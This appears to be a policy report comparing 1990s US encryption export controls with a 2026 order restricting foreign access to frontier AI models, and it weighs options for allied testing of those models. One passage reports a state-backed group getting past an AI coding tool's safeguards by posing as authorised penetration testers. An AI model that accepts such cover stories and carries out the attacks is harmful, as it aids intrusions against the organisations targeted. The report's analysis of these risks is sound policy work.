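The figures cannot be added together because many servers were open to more than one attack. They cover vulnerable servers, not actual break-ins, and FREAK also required a vulnerable browser. For Logjam, the paper gives 3.4% in its summary of results but 4.9% in its description of the scan.

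The export rules were only one cause. Browser makers introduced the bug behind FREAK, the 1999 web standard still included the export-grade methods, and administrators left them on for another 15 years. But American law was the only reason engineers had to build 512-bit and 40-bit options into these systems. Adrian argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted the rules before the designers finished SSL version 3 in 1996.

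### Allies who depended on the weaker version

Foreign customers often could not tell how weak their version was. The 1996 government study found that buyers had no way to measure a product's real strength, so they sometimes preferred a foreign label to an American one. Some European governments and local security firms told customers that every American encryption product had a back door. The advisory committee said this misread American policy, perhaps deliberately, but the claim became harder to dismiss after the news from Sweden.

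Organisations with money and technical staff could protect themselves. More than 100 financial companies used Brokat's software, and Baltimore's customers included the Bank of England. Others kept whatever encryption came with their software.

Weaker encryption abroad created risks at home too. The National Research Council warned that a spy seeking an American company's secrets would attack wherever the encryption protecting them was weakest, which might be a foreign partner's office. By 2015, the export-grade options also threatened Americans with modern browsers. Adrian concludes that governments "cannot assign cryptography based on nationality", because internet traffic constantly crosses borders and the software cannot determine a user's citizenship.

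Allies also had to wait for stronger encryption after the law changed. When Washington allowed strong encryption to be sold abroad, foreign Lotus Notes customers could legally install the North American version. But the program automatically used weaker encryption for any user whose ID file came from the international version. Until release 5.0.4, the only remedy was to install the North American version and create a new ID, according to Lotus's guidance in *US export regulation changes*.

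## Why did the United States reverse its encryption controls?

Lotus could sell its version with strong encryption abroad because the United States dropped most of its export limits in January 2000. The government had defended those limits through the 1990s, though officials had already loosened them several times.

| Rule in force from | What companies could export more easily | Main condition |
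|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Products with keys up to 40 bits | One of two approved RSA algorithms |
| December 1996 | Products with keys up to 56 bits, for two years | A plan to develop key recovery |
| December 1998 | 56-bit products for nearly anyone; 128-bit products for banks, health care and online shops in 46 countries | No key recovery plan needed |
| January 2000 | Any key length, for private customers nearly everywhere | A review of the product, and reports on some sales |
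| October 2000 | Any key length, for private and government customers in 23 countries | A request for review, without waiting for the answer |

### Clipper and key recovery

The 1992 deal on 40-bit products came as the Cold War ended and computer companies were looking for foreign customers. Diffie and Landau think officials saw it as a stopgap. In early 1993 the Clinton administration moved to replace DES with a stronger 80-bit algorithm, used in a chip called Clipper. Under an arrangement called key escrow, federal agencies would hold a copy of each chip's key, split into parts, so that the government could still read the messages. The government adopted the standard, but few people used it. Foreign buyers had reason to refuse Clipper because American agencies would hold their keys.

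The administration then promoted "key recovery", partly because "key escrow" had a bad name. In the version that American officials presented in London, users would leave a copy of their key with a private company, in the United States or abroad. The company would return the copy to users who lost their key, and would give it to police who had proper authority. The officials aimed to make such systems "the dominant form of technology in the commercial market", according to their speaking notes, which the British campaign group Cyber-Rights & Cyber-Liberties (UK) released as *Transcript of a US Presentation given at a US/UK Government Meeting*.

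### The bargain of 1996

The US government could not make anyone use key recovery, but it could reward companies that developed it. On 15 November 1996 President Clinton signed Executive Order 13026, which moved all encryption not designed for military use from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list. The department's Bureau of Export Administration, now called BIS, published the new rules on 30 December. Companies could export products with key recovery, using keys of any length, after a single review. For two years they could also export 56-bit products without it if they submitted a business plan for developing key recovery.

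The move to Commerce helped companies less than they might have hoped because Clinton exempted encryption from the department's usual duty to consider foreign alternatives, as the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption* explains. The State Department's licensing staff moved to Commerce along with the licensing work. A memorandum accompanying Clinton's *Executive Order 13026* (1996) required officials to put encryption back on the Munitions List if a new export statute could not maintain adequate controls.

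### Persuading the allies

A week after Clinton signed the order, the State Department instructed its encryption envoy, David Aaron, to explain American policy to key countries and ask for their views. According to the department's *Transcript of a Signal From Washington to the US Embassies* (1996), he was also to persuade them to accept the principle that governments need timely "lawful access" to encrypted material.

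Aaron's reception varied by country. According to EPIC (1998), a privacy group that sued to obtain his travel records, Japan's government asked him to keep the meetings secret, and the American embassy in Tokyo suggested that his delegation take the airport bus. Britain was more welcoming. On 20 December 1996 Aaron's team gave British officials the draft Commerce rules and invited comments, according to a summary of released papers by Cyber-Rights & Cyber-Liberties (UK). Commerce published the rules ten days later, so the British had little time to influence them.

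In January 1997 Aaron told a conference that several trading partners had misgivings about the freer export of 56-bit products, according to Reuters' *U.S. Encryption Envoy Seeks Industry Cooperation* (1997). He also claimed that allies supported key recovery. Marc Rotenberg, EPIC's director, disputed this and pointed out that Japan, Germany, Australia and Canada were promoting their own encryption capabilities.

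The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted guidelines on encryption in March 1997. American officials had wanted the guidelines to recognise a right of lawful access, but they allowed governments to provide for such access without requiring it. They also called for the market to drive the development of encryption. Even so, Robert Litt of the Justice Department told Congress that September that "a consensus is now emerging throughout much of the world" in favour of key recovery or similar systems (Litt, 1997, *Testimony of Robert S. Litt Deputy Assistant Attorney General Concerning Encryption*).

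### What did 33 countries agree in Vienna?

The next test of that consensus came in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control forum that then had 33 members, including the United States, Japan, Russia and most of Europe. In December 1998 the members agreed to stop controlling encryption products with keys up to 56 bits, and mass-market products with keys up to 64 bits. In return, they gave up an exemption that had let them export mass-market encryption software with keys of any length.

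The American and German governments described the result very differently. American officials said they had persuaded other leading countries to impose strict new controls (Pressman, *U.S. Says Got Curb On Global Encryption Trade*, 1998). Aaron praised the agreement for "leveling the playing field for exporters" (USIS Washington File, *U.S. Praises Encryption Controls Decision*, 1998). Five days later the German economics ministry announced that members had relaxed the controls and that "certain states" had failed to win special treatment for key recovery. Kuner, who translated the announcement, identifies those states as the United States (*German Government Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar*, 1998).

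The disagreement arose partly because the countries had started from different rules. The United States and Australia had never used the old exemption for mass-market encryption, so the new limits were looser than their own rules. Australian officials saw the agreement as a relaxation, as Taylor (1998) reported in *preliminary Wassenaar details from three countries*. But in countries that had used the exemption, companies' 128-bit mass-market software now fell under a new limit. The Germans were right about key recovery, though, which had been the main American goal for two years.

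The agreement was also weaker than the American announcement suggested. *The Wassenaar Arrangement and Encryption Exports* (1999) explains that it was not binding and that each member had to write its own law. The 64-bit limit would lapse after two years unless members renewed it. Several major countries soon indicated that they would not add restrictions, according to *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), a survey by GILC, a coalition of civil liberties groups.

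### Reno's letter and the September announcement

European governments moved towards freer encryption in 1999. France had long restricted its own citizens' use of it, but in January Prime Minister Lionel Jospin announced that they could freely use keys of up to 128 bits, instead of 40. In June the German cabinet adopted a policy based on the free availability of encryption products.

Shortly before the German decision, US Attorney General Janet Reno complained in a letter to the German justice minister, Herta Däubler-Gmelin, that some Wassenaar members still did not control encryption software distributed over the internet. Reno warned that this would make the Wassenaar controls "immaterial". Telepolis' *USA urges ban on encryption products over the Internet* published the letter. Hubertus Soquat, an adviser at the German economics ministry, would not confirm that the letter existed, but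 told the magazine that Germany could not meet such a demand. Soquat was convinced that Washington was using encryption policy at least partly for economic ends.

On 16 September, less than four months after Reno's letter, the White House announced that American companies would be able to sell encryption of any strength to private customers in most of the world. The detailed rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), took effect on 14 January. It allowed people to post free encryption source code online without a review if they told the Bureau where it was, so the United States now accepted, for source code, much of what Reno had asked Germany to stop.

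Officials were reluctant to admit that they had given way. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), Reno said in her prepared remarks that the new policy "substantially relaxes export controls", but she answered "No" when a reporter asked whether it relaxed restrictions. William Reinsch, a senior Commerce official, argued that the policy was consistent with the Vienna agreement because products above the agreed key lengths would still need a technical review, and companies would export them under a licence exception, a standing permission that replaces individual licences. His argument was legally sound, but an ally that had required individual licences at Washington's urging would have had good reason to feel misled.

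### Did Washington consult its allies?

American officials consulted allies mainly when they wanted those allies to adopt controls. They discussed key recovery with allies from 1996 and negotiated the Vienna agreement over two years. For the September 1999 change, the White House's *Administration Announces New Approach to Encryption* (1999) lists consultations with industry, privacy groups and Congress, but with no foreign government. The section on consulting other countries in the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) covers the Vienna agreement and American efforts to spread controls, but does not mention any talks about the September change. Officials may have warned some allies privately, but neither document contains any sign of it.

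In June 2000 the EU agreed to free encryption exports among its members and to several close partners. Reports about ECHELON, an interception network run by the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries, had persuaded many Europeans that Washington was spying on their businesses. Diffie and Landau write that this ended European cooperation on encryption. Washington had promised in the January rule to protect American exporters if the EU freed these exports, and in July the White House announced matching changes. The Department of Commerce (2000) published the final rule in October, covering the 15 EU members, Australia, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Poland and Switzerland.

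### Which explanation fits best?

Each explanation accounts for a different part of the change, but the most important was probably that the Defense Department had come to need strong commercial encryption itself. Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre told the September briefing that the department had written the first draft of the new strategy. *Preserving America's Privacy and Security in the Next Century* (Cohen, Reno and colleagues, 1999) states that 95% of the department's communications used public circuits or commercial software and hardware. If export rules discouraged companies from building strong security into ordinary products, the department had to buy expensive custom ones.

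The intelligence agencies also planned to change how they worked. Hamre said they would need new tools, and that reports on exports would help them understand the encryption they faced. This looks like a shift from keeping foreign encryption weak to finding ways around strong encryption, though evidence of how well it worked would be classified. Diffie and Landau add that key recovery had come to suit the police, who use court orders to investigate individuals, more than agencies that monitor communications in bulk. The intelligence agencies therefore defended the controls less vigorously.

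Hamre had a motive to deny defeat, since he had just read a news report that the White House had abandoned national security. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, called the decision "a severe blow to national security interests" in a news story reposted by Widescreen Review. Even so, Hamre's account explains why the department was willing to give up limits on key length but fought to keep product reviews and reports.

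Pressure from industry and Congress better explains the timing. A bill called SAFE, which would have freed most encryption exports from controls, had passed five House committees and was heading for a vote. Hamre objected that it would remove the reviews and reports. By acting first, the administration gave companies most of what they wanted and kept the power to change the rules later. But McCullagh (1999) pointed out in *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change* that Clinton had threatened a veto and opponents in the Senate could have blocked the bill, so it probably would not have forced the change alone. Vice President Gore also wanted Silicon Valley's support for his presidential campaign, though McCullagh thought its executives cared more about other issues, such as internet taxes.

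The government's court losses could explain why it changed its treatment of source code, since the January rule gave it a way to avoid a rehearing of Bernstein's case. But the appeals court had not ruled on object code, so the case cannot explain why the government also relaxed controls on ordinary commercial products.

Faster computers had made the old key limits hard to defend, which helps explain why officials relaxed them in 1998. But in 1999 they could have raised the limit again instead of dropping it. Hamre's reason for dropping it was that the rules, which varied by country, industry and key length, had become so complicated that people made mistakes. Officials also rejected few licence applications. They turned down 20 of 1,749, or about 1%, in the 1999 financial year, although companies that expected a refusal may not have applied.

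Foreign competition is a weaker explanation for the September decision than officials suggested. In its report on 1998, the Bureau had told Congress that nothing seriously threatened American dominance of the software market. By September, Cohen and colleagues were citing the growing sophistication of foreign products. The foreign industry can't have changed that much in nine months, so competition was probably more a justification than a cause. But it was clearly the reason in October 2000, when the Department of Commerce wrote that it was acting so that the EU's changes would not disadvantage American companies.

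### What remained after 2000?

The government kept several controls. Most new commercial products still needed a technical review, and companies had to report some foreign sales. Exporters also needed a licence to sell specialised products to governments outside the favoured countries. When a reporter asked why sales to governments would still need licences, Commerce Secretary William Daley mentioned foreign policy, and Hamre added, "Because we insisted on it." Diffie and Landau note that the rules also kept products that protect large communications networks out of the freer "retail" category, and that national networks were the main target of American eavesdropping.

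The embargo on Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria also continued, and it covered their nationals as well as their territory. From January 2000, American companies could share encryption technology with most other foreign employees in the United States without a review, and in October the Commerce Department clarified that this included interns and contractors. A British engineer in California could therefore work on her employer's encryption, while an Iranian colleague on the same kind of visa still faced a limit based on citizenship.

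## How far does the encryption record apply to frontier models?

In October 2026, The Information, a technology news site, asked the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line. He said they were and cited the old limits on exporting encryption (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Critics of the June order cite the same limits as proof that controls on software fail.

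### The debate over the comparison

Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, argues that Washington has repeated the mistake it made with encryption. Officials loosened the encryption rules in 1996, according to Cody, because they could not contain published mathematics. Cody accepts that controls on chip-making equipment have slowed China, since chips are heavy and few companies make them, but expects controls on models to fail because someone can send a trained model abroad as a file in seconds.

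Security companies have made a similar case. Corgea's *The Crypto Wars Are Back* argues that attackers would not apply for an export licence, so the burden falls on defenders who work in the open. LMG Security's *Washington Calls AI a Weapon* (2026) warns clients that a ban moves a capability elsewhere without eliminating it. The academic paper *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) calls the parallel between encryption and frontier AI "close".

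The main objection is that a hosted model, unlike an encryption program, stays under its developer's control. Corgea concedes that this gives the government "a real chokepoint", which makes a restriction easier to enforce than it was for encryption. ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability*, a sponsored post, also draws the parallel with encryption but notes that a government can now have access withdrawn entirely. Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, compares American control over Fable to China's control over magnets and Iran's over the Strait of Hormuz in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. He does not discuss encryption, but his comparison implies nearly the opposite of Cody's.

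Hoefer (2026) adds in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that export law does not fit a continuous service well because it was written for transfers of identifiable items.

The National Research Council found that the encryption controls had noticeably slowed the use of encryption around the world, a finding left out by critics who say the controls simply failed. US-first access is also meant only to cause delay, so the precedent damages it less than Cody suggests. Michael's use of the precedent fits another aim the Council identified, which was to let officials influence what companies built. Anthropic needs officials' goodwill to sell abroad, as Netscape did then.

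### The two technologies compared

| Feature | Encryption software in the 1990s | Hosted frontier model | Does the likeness hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | One copy abroad could supply everyone | Users never receive a copy | No, unless the weights get out |
| Effort to build | One skilled programmer could do it | Thousands of advanced chips | No |
| Effect | Mainly protects its user | Helps both attackers and defenders | Partly |
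| What the supplier sees | Nothing after the sale | Requests and answers | No |
| Suppliers | Hundreds of products in dozens of countries | A few firms, mostly American | Partly, because open-weight models follow |

Nobody could recall PGP once it had reached the internet, but Anthropic can end a user's access to Fable at any moment. It can also replace an old version for everyone, so a weak foreign version of a hosted model would be unlikely to linger for 15 years as export-grade encryption did.

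The comparison with encryption applies again if someone steals or publishes a model's weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that open-weight models resemble encryption more than centrifuges, and that governments should therefore concentrate on controlling hardware.

Distillation falls between these cases. Leicht's *Cut Off* cites reports that distillation partly explains the success of developers six to nine months behind the frontier, such as China's DeepSeek. Developers who distil a model need almost unrestricted access to it, so the model's own developer can interrupt them, whereas nobody could interrupt a person who had a copy of PGP. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that officials acted in June partly because they feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. Anthropic said the government never raised the issue.

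A frontier model takes far more effort to build than Bernstein's encryption program, which filled less than four printed pages. The AI Diffusion Rule, an American regulation of January 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. If one chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a fair assumption for Nvidia's H100, then 10,000 chips need about nine and a half months to reach that total.

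AI and cryptography looked more alike in 2018, when *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* suggested that governments might by default control AI much as they had controlled cryptography, partly because both ran on general-purpose hardware. Training a frontier model now takes large numbers of specialised chips, which a government can count and license. Running a finished model takes far fewer, so this difference from cryptography matters much less once the weights are public.

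Encryption hides a foreign army's messages from American intelligence, but it does not break into anything. Mythos can write working attack code, so officials have a stronger reason to delay its spread than they had with encryption. Defenders who have to wait for it also lose more.

A closer precedent is the controls on "intrusion software" that members of the Wassenaar Arrangement adopted in 2013. Katie Moussouris, who served on the American expert group that renegotiated the wording, writes for Luta Security that it was so broad that it also covered reporting software flaws and responding to break-ins. Researchers and companies objected, and the Commerce Department withdrew its proposed rule for implementing the controls. After years of talks, the negotiators won exemptions for defensive work. Governments can therefore write limits based on what a technology is used for, but the first attempt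 may also restrict the people it should protect.

Netscape did not know what its customers encrypted, but a frontier AI developer can screen every request and try to enforce limits based on purpose. In Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, the security expert Alex Stamos explains that Fable's classifier can cut off a request that looks malicious.

A classifier can't detect a user's motives, though. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. The attackers had posed as a security company doing authorised tests. By Anthropic's estimate, the tool did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Cody treats the case as evidence that no export rule could work, because the requests looked the same as a defender's. But Anthropic could reconstruct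 what the attackers had done, which the seller of an encryption program could not have done. If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, Anthropic could have seen no more of their activity than Netscape could see of its users'.

Frontier models come from far fewer firms than encryption products did. But more than 100 security experts argued in an open letter to Lutnick that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi 2.7, a Chinese open model, as alternatives, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*.

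The alternatives to Mythos Preview were similar but less capable. Cody reports that in AISI's tests GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network in one of ten attempts, and that Mythos Preview had succeeded more often. Open-weight models were some months further behind, so an American limit can delay foreign access to comparable capabilities for some time. To limit encryption in the 1990s, the US government had to persuade dozens of other governments to restrict their own companies. It can now restrict most leading AI suppliers directly, but not the Chinese developers who publish open models.

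### Does this make enforcement easier?

Switching a hosted model off for everyone is much easier than stopping the spread of encryption was. In June, Anthropic did it within hours.

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* goes too far in claiming that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, with serial numbers to track and storage sites to inspect. Anthropic's servers were a chokepoint, and the shutdown worked. Limiting access by organisation is also practical when there are few customers, as with the first partners for GPT-5.6.

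R Street Institute's argument about citizenship is stronger. The details customers give at sign-up don't prove nationality, and some are easy to fake, since a virtual private network (VPN) can disguise a user's location. An American can also forward the model's answers to anyone.

Identity checks would solve only part of this. ISACA notes that Anthropic changed its privacy terms days after the order so that it could ask users for proof of identity. Even if every customer provided it, Anthropic would know who opened each account but not who was using it.

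Sorting people by citizenship is therefore about as hard as it was for Netscape. Netscape responded by giving most users, including most Americans, a weaker product, whereas Anthropic gave nobody access. A badly drawn rule can also do more damage when the government can reliably cut off a model.

Critics sometimes exaggerate that damage. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, write that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born, and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most of the laboratories' engineers. But the June order did not cover naturalised citizens or green-card holders, so it must have excluded a smaller share, though that share could still have been large.

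Controls on hosted access also leave other routes open. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), published two months before the order, warned that "any single point of control will be circumvented". It recommended several layers of control, including limits on the computing power used for training and on access to finished models.

### Have allies moved to other models since June?

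Governments and companies have announced a good deal, but the available figures mostly describe trends that began before the order.

In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans to design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The European Commission presented a technological sovereignty package, with a strategy for European open-source tools and a proposed law to expand computing infrastructure. RUSI describes both but does not report any resulting spending or use. The package must have taken months to prepare, so the June order can't have been its original cause. The British companies probably also needed more than a few days to agree on their project. The cut-off may still have made both easier to defend politically.

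Some suppliers used the dispute to advertise their models. On 13 June, the day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open model and promised access without borders. The next day, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen, the open model family from China's Alibaba. Japan's Sakana offered Fugu Ultra as a frontier product without "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser call all three launches responses to the American restriction. That may be true of the timing and marketing, but a model like GLM-5.2 takes much longer than a day to train.

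On OpenRouter, a platform that lets customers send requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models accounted for less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of the use of its top models in 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Their article appeared on 1 July, so almost all of the rise came before the order. OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, so they are a poor guide to what a British bank or a French ministry uses.

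Other signs of Chinese success also have earlier origins. RUSI mentions that Qwen is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and that Singapore's national programme builds on it. Downloads show interest, but not how much people use a model or whether they have stopped using an American one.

Experts disagree about the effect on Chinese developers. CEPA, a think tank, wrote after the reversal that Chinese competitors were gaining ground. Moussouris thought the cut-off had inconvenienced them because they distil American models, but had not slowed them down. Neither measured the effect of 18 days without Fable, which was probably too small to detect.

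Researchers could also leave. Graylin and Rosenwasser warn that the United States depends on people trained abroad, but they report no departures caused by the order. A convincing test of the order's effects would compare hiring, spending or use by foreign customers before and after June, allowing for the earlier trend.

If allies do move, they have fewer good options than encryption customers had. In the 1990s, a German bank could buy encryption from a German company that was stronger than the American export version. Some countries have now funded national AI models, but the United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI* finds that none has matched the leading American or Chinese ones. Froman sees a choice between American models that Washington can withdraw and open models, mostly Chinese, that are slightly less capable and carry other risks. The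 University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) treats possible withdrawal as a threat to critical infrastructure but calls sovereign control "a complex problem".

High costs therefore slow the shift away from American models, at least among countries that want the best ones. But the encryption controls mainly pushed work to friendly countries such as Germany and Australia, while the easiest substitutes for American models now come from China, so even a small shift could worry Washington more than the earlier one did.

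### The AI Diffusion Rule and the reversals of 2026

Washington had tried to control models before the June order. In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited exports of advanced chips and created the first export-control category for model weights. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the category applied above the 10^26 threshold but exempted most weights, including published weights and those of closed models less powerful than the best open ones.

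The rule let companies based in 18 close partner countries, including Britain, Canada and Japan, receive controlled weights under a standing exception, while exporters to most other countries were likely to be refused. Because the rule dealt with weights, a foreigner could still send questions to a model on an American server.

BIS announced the decision to rescind the rule on 13 May 2025, almost four months after President Trump returned to office and two days before companies had to comply. Rozenshtein incorrectly writes that Trump rescinded it immediately on his return. The new administration said that the rule had "stifled American innovation", according to the Harvard Law Review.

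Thirteen months later, the same administration issued a much cruder control, which did not distinguish between countries and covered remote use of models as well as their weights. The withdrawn rule would have treated Britain far better, and the officials who wrote it had to publish their criteria.

The reversals also happened for different reasons. Officials loosened the encryption rules in stages as pressure built over several years. The Diffusion Rule ended because a new administration disliked it, before anyone had to comply with it. Officials lifted the June order after Anthropic added safeguards. They restored access to Mythos for American companies and government agencies first. This may indicate that the government needed the product itself, as the Defense Department had come to need commercial encryption, but the evidence is thin.

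Cody thinks the June reversal showed how hard it was to sustain the order while other companies offered similar abilities. That is possible, but the AI controls lasted only 18 days, too short a time to tell. The weaknesses of the encryption controls became visible because those controls lasted much longer. The administration has not given up the method either, since Michael defended it almost four months after the order ended.

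Hoefer points out that officials have still not openly chosen between two approaches. They could restrict a model only if it lets an adversary do something that other available models do not, or they could restrict any model with a dangerous ability. The first approach keeps controls rare but requires detailed knowledge of models around the world. The second is easier to apply and lets officials act before an ability has spread too widely to be withdrawn, but it could cover almost every frontier model.

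For most of the 1990s, Washington controlled encryption regardless of foreign alternatives, and President Clinton exempted it from the usual duty to consider them. Anthropic argued in its defence in June that alternatives mattered, because other public models could find the same flaws. The Diffusion Rule combined a fixed threshold, like the 40-bit limit on encryption keys, with an exemption for models weaker than the best open ones. The threshold would have covered more models each year as computing became cheaper, but the exemption would have narrowed the control as open-weight developers caught up.

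## What arrangements would let allies test restricted models?

American law gives allied evaluators no right to test a restricted model. The Diffusion Rule included a standing exception for companies in 18 friendly countries, but the US government never enforced the rule.

A good replacement would survive a sudden order like Lutnick's, give evaluators the model before release, let them examine it closely, and add little risk of a leak. Every option has a weakness on at least one of these points.

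| Arrangement | Does access survive a sudden order? | How early? | How deep? | Added leak risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving organisations | Only if officials keep them on the list | When officials choose | Whatever the developer offers | Small for each organisation |
| Standing exemption in export law | Yes if Congress writes it, probably not if it is only a regulation | Before release, if it covers unreleased models | Depends on what it excludes | Depends on its conditions |
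| Secure facility or cleared staff | No | Before release | Deepest | Lowest for that depth |
| Joint testing with CAISI | Shared results might, direct access would not | Alongside the American review | Up to CAISI's own level | Low, if the model stays on American systems |
| An ally's own law | No, but it can outweigh an informal request | Before local release | Whatever the law demands | Depends on the method of access |

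### Approving organisations

Delegates at the G7 summit in June discussed a "trusted partners" scheme with American officials, mainly Lutnick. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reports that the scheme would have exempted a limited number of partners, which could have been countries or companies, from the ban on foreigners. The leaders promised closer cooperation on AI in their joint statement (B.T., *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens*, 2026), but the G7 has no formal powers to carry this out.

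Approving a whole country would cover its testing institute, but it could also give thousands of companies access. Approving AISI by name would add one organisation and take little drafting. In the passage of his 26 June letter that Axios published, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for any "export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of Mythos 5 to the organisations in an annex. That wording covers recipients in the UK as well as the US, so he could have restored AISI's access by adding its name to the annex.

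Officials can withdraw this kind of approval whenever they choose. When the Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, it reserved the right to reimpose them if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). AISI could therefore lose access to a model because of something Anthropic did. RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiers of access, but asks who sets them, on what published criteria, and how an organisation that is denied access can appeal. The June list had no published criteria and no known appeal process.

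### Checking citizens or vetting organisations

Lists of organisations are much easier to run than citizenship checks, as an example with invented numbers shows. If a developer checked the citizenship of 100 million users and got 1% of cases wrong, it would misclassify 1 million people. Officials vetting 200 organisations with the same error rate would make about two mistakes.

| Invented figures | Checking 100 million users | Vetting 200 organisations |
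|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions at 1% | 1 million | 2 |
| Time for each decision | 2 minutes | 40 hours |
| Total time | 3.3 million hours | 8,000 hours |
| Staff needed for a year, at 1,800 hours each | About 1,850 | Between 4 and 5 |

The citizenship check would let in 600,000 foreigners and shut out 400,000 Americans. Spies would probably get through more than 1% of the time, because they can use forged papers or an American's account. A 40-hour review gives officials time to ask how an organisation stores its passwords and who will use the model, neither of which they can learn from a passport.

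A mistake about an organisation does more damage, though. Wrongly approving two organisations with 500 users each would give 1,000 people a model that may have fewer safeguards than the public version. Vetting also doesn't help the other users of a public product. It would have suited Mythos 5 in June and the handful of allied evaluators, but it could not have replaced general access to Fable 5.

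### The AUKUS exemption

Governments can also write an exemption before a crisis, so that access does not depend on one official's list. The United States did this for weapons under AUKUS, its defence pact with Australia and Britain. Since 1 September 2024, a State Department exemption has let companies and other bodies in the three countries exchange many military items and related know-how without individual licences. Both sender and recipient must be authorised users, and the governments vet and list those in Britain and Australia. The items must stay within the three countries, and the most sensitive technologies are on an exclusion list and still need ordinary licences.

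This exemption doesn't cover commercial AI models, which fall under the Commerce Department's rules, but Congress could create a similar one for named allied evaluators whose governments met agreed security standards. If officials excluded unreleased models or versions without safeguards, as they might well want to, the new exemption would give AISI roughly the access it can already get from a public account.

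AUKUS also shows how long such arrangements take to set up. The three governments announced the pact in September 2021. In December 2023, Congress told the State Department to create the exemption if the department found the partners' export controls comparable to America's. The exemption took effect almost three years after the pact was announced. That is a long time in AI, so allies would need to start work on an arrangement well before the next order.

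A commerce secretary could override an exemption in an ordinary regulation with an "is informed" letter. In April 2024 the Commerce Department removed most of its own licence requirements for Australia and Britain, treating them nearly as well as Canada, but Lutnick's letter still imposed a new requirement on exports to Britain. To prevent this, Congress would have to put the exemption in a statute and say that such letters cannot override it. Members would probably insist on an exception for emergencies, and officials had described the situation in June as an emergency.

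### What the intrusion-software dispute shows

The other precedent is an exemption for a particular purpose. The Wassenaar controls of December 2013 covered equipment and software for creating or delivering "intrusion software", as well as the technology for developing it. Intrusion software gets past a computer's defences to take data or change how a program runs. Their targets included companies that sold hacking tools to repressive governments.

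The controls also covered defensive work. A researcher who finds a flaw in a foreign company's product may send the company working attack code to prove the flaw exists. Under the American rule proposed in May 2015, she might have needed a licence first. An incident team with staff in several countries might have needed licences to discuss an attack while it was happening.

After renegotiating, the Wassenaar members agreed in December 2017 that the controls on technology would not apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure covers reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. The Commerce Department published its rule in October 2021, almost eight years after the original agreement. The rule included a licence exception that also allowed most other defensive exports.

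A similar exemption for AI could let developers and evaluators of any citizenship exchange what they need to find and fix a model's flaws. A British researcher at Anthropic could then have worked on the bypass that Amazon found. But anyone can claim to be testing, as the group that used Claude Code for break-ins in 2025 did. Vulnerability disclosure has some protection against misuse because the information goes to whoever can repair the product. AI testing gives the tester access to the model itself, so the exemption would also need a list of approved evaluators.

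Mayer Brown suggests that once BIS has worked out which technical features worry it, it could publish a control in a temporary category that the regulations reserve for newly sensitive items. Developers would then know the thresholds in advance. BIS could publish the exemption for evaluators alongside them, which it can't easily do in a confidential letter to one company.

### Testing in a secure facility

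Legal permission does not settle how an evaluator should handle the model. The most detailed public guidance comes from Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a RUSI paper that draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Its Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each security risk. These are some of the ratings:

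| What the tester gets | Model theft | Jailbreaks | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Medium | High | Low |
| A view of its internals | High | Medium | High |
| The ability to change its internals | Medium | High | Medium |
| Results of earlier tests | Not rated | Medium | High |

The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. Google supported the work. The paper leaves out access by government regulators, so the matrix fits AISI, a government body without regulatory powers, better than it fits the EU AI Office.

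Even the shallowest access carries some risk, since an adversary can distil a model by questioning it. But the risk of theft is highest when testers can see the internals, and a secure facility helps most with those tests. By contrast, in 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers unrestricted access to the files of its LLaMA model, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network.

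Testers would work in a secure facility, either at the developer's office or on machines it controls. The paper recommends secure enclaves, which are protected hardware where staff can use the weights without removing them, and systems that block data exports. Developers would log each session and make credentials expire automatically. Both sides would share responsibility for screening staff, and the developer could give deeper access to people with a higher clearance.

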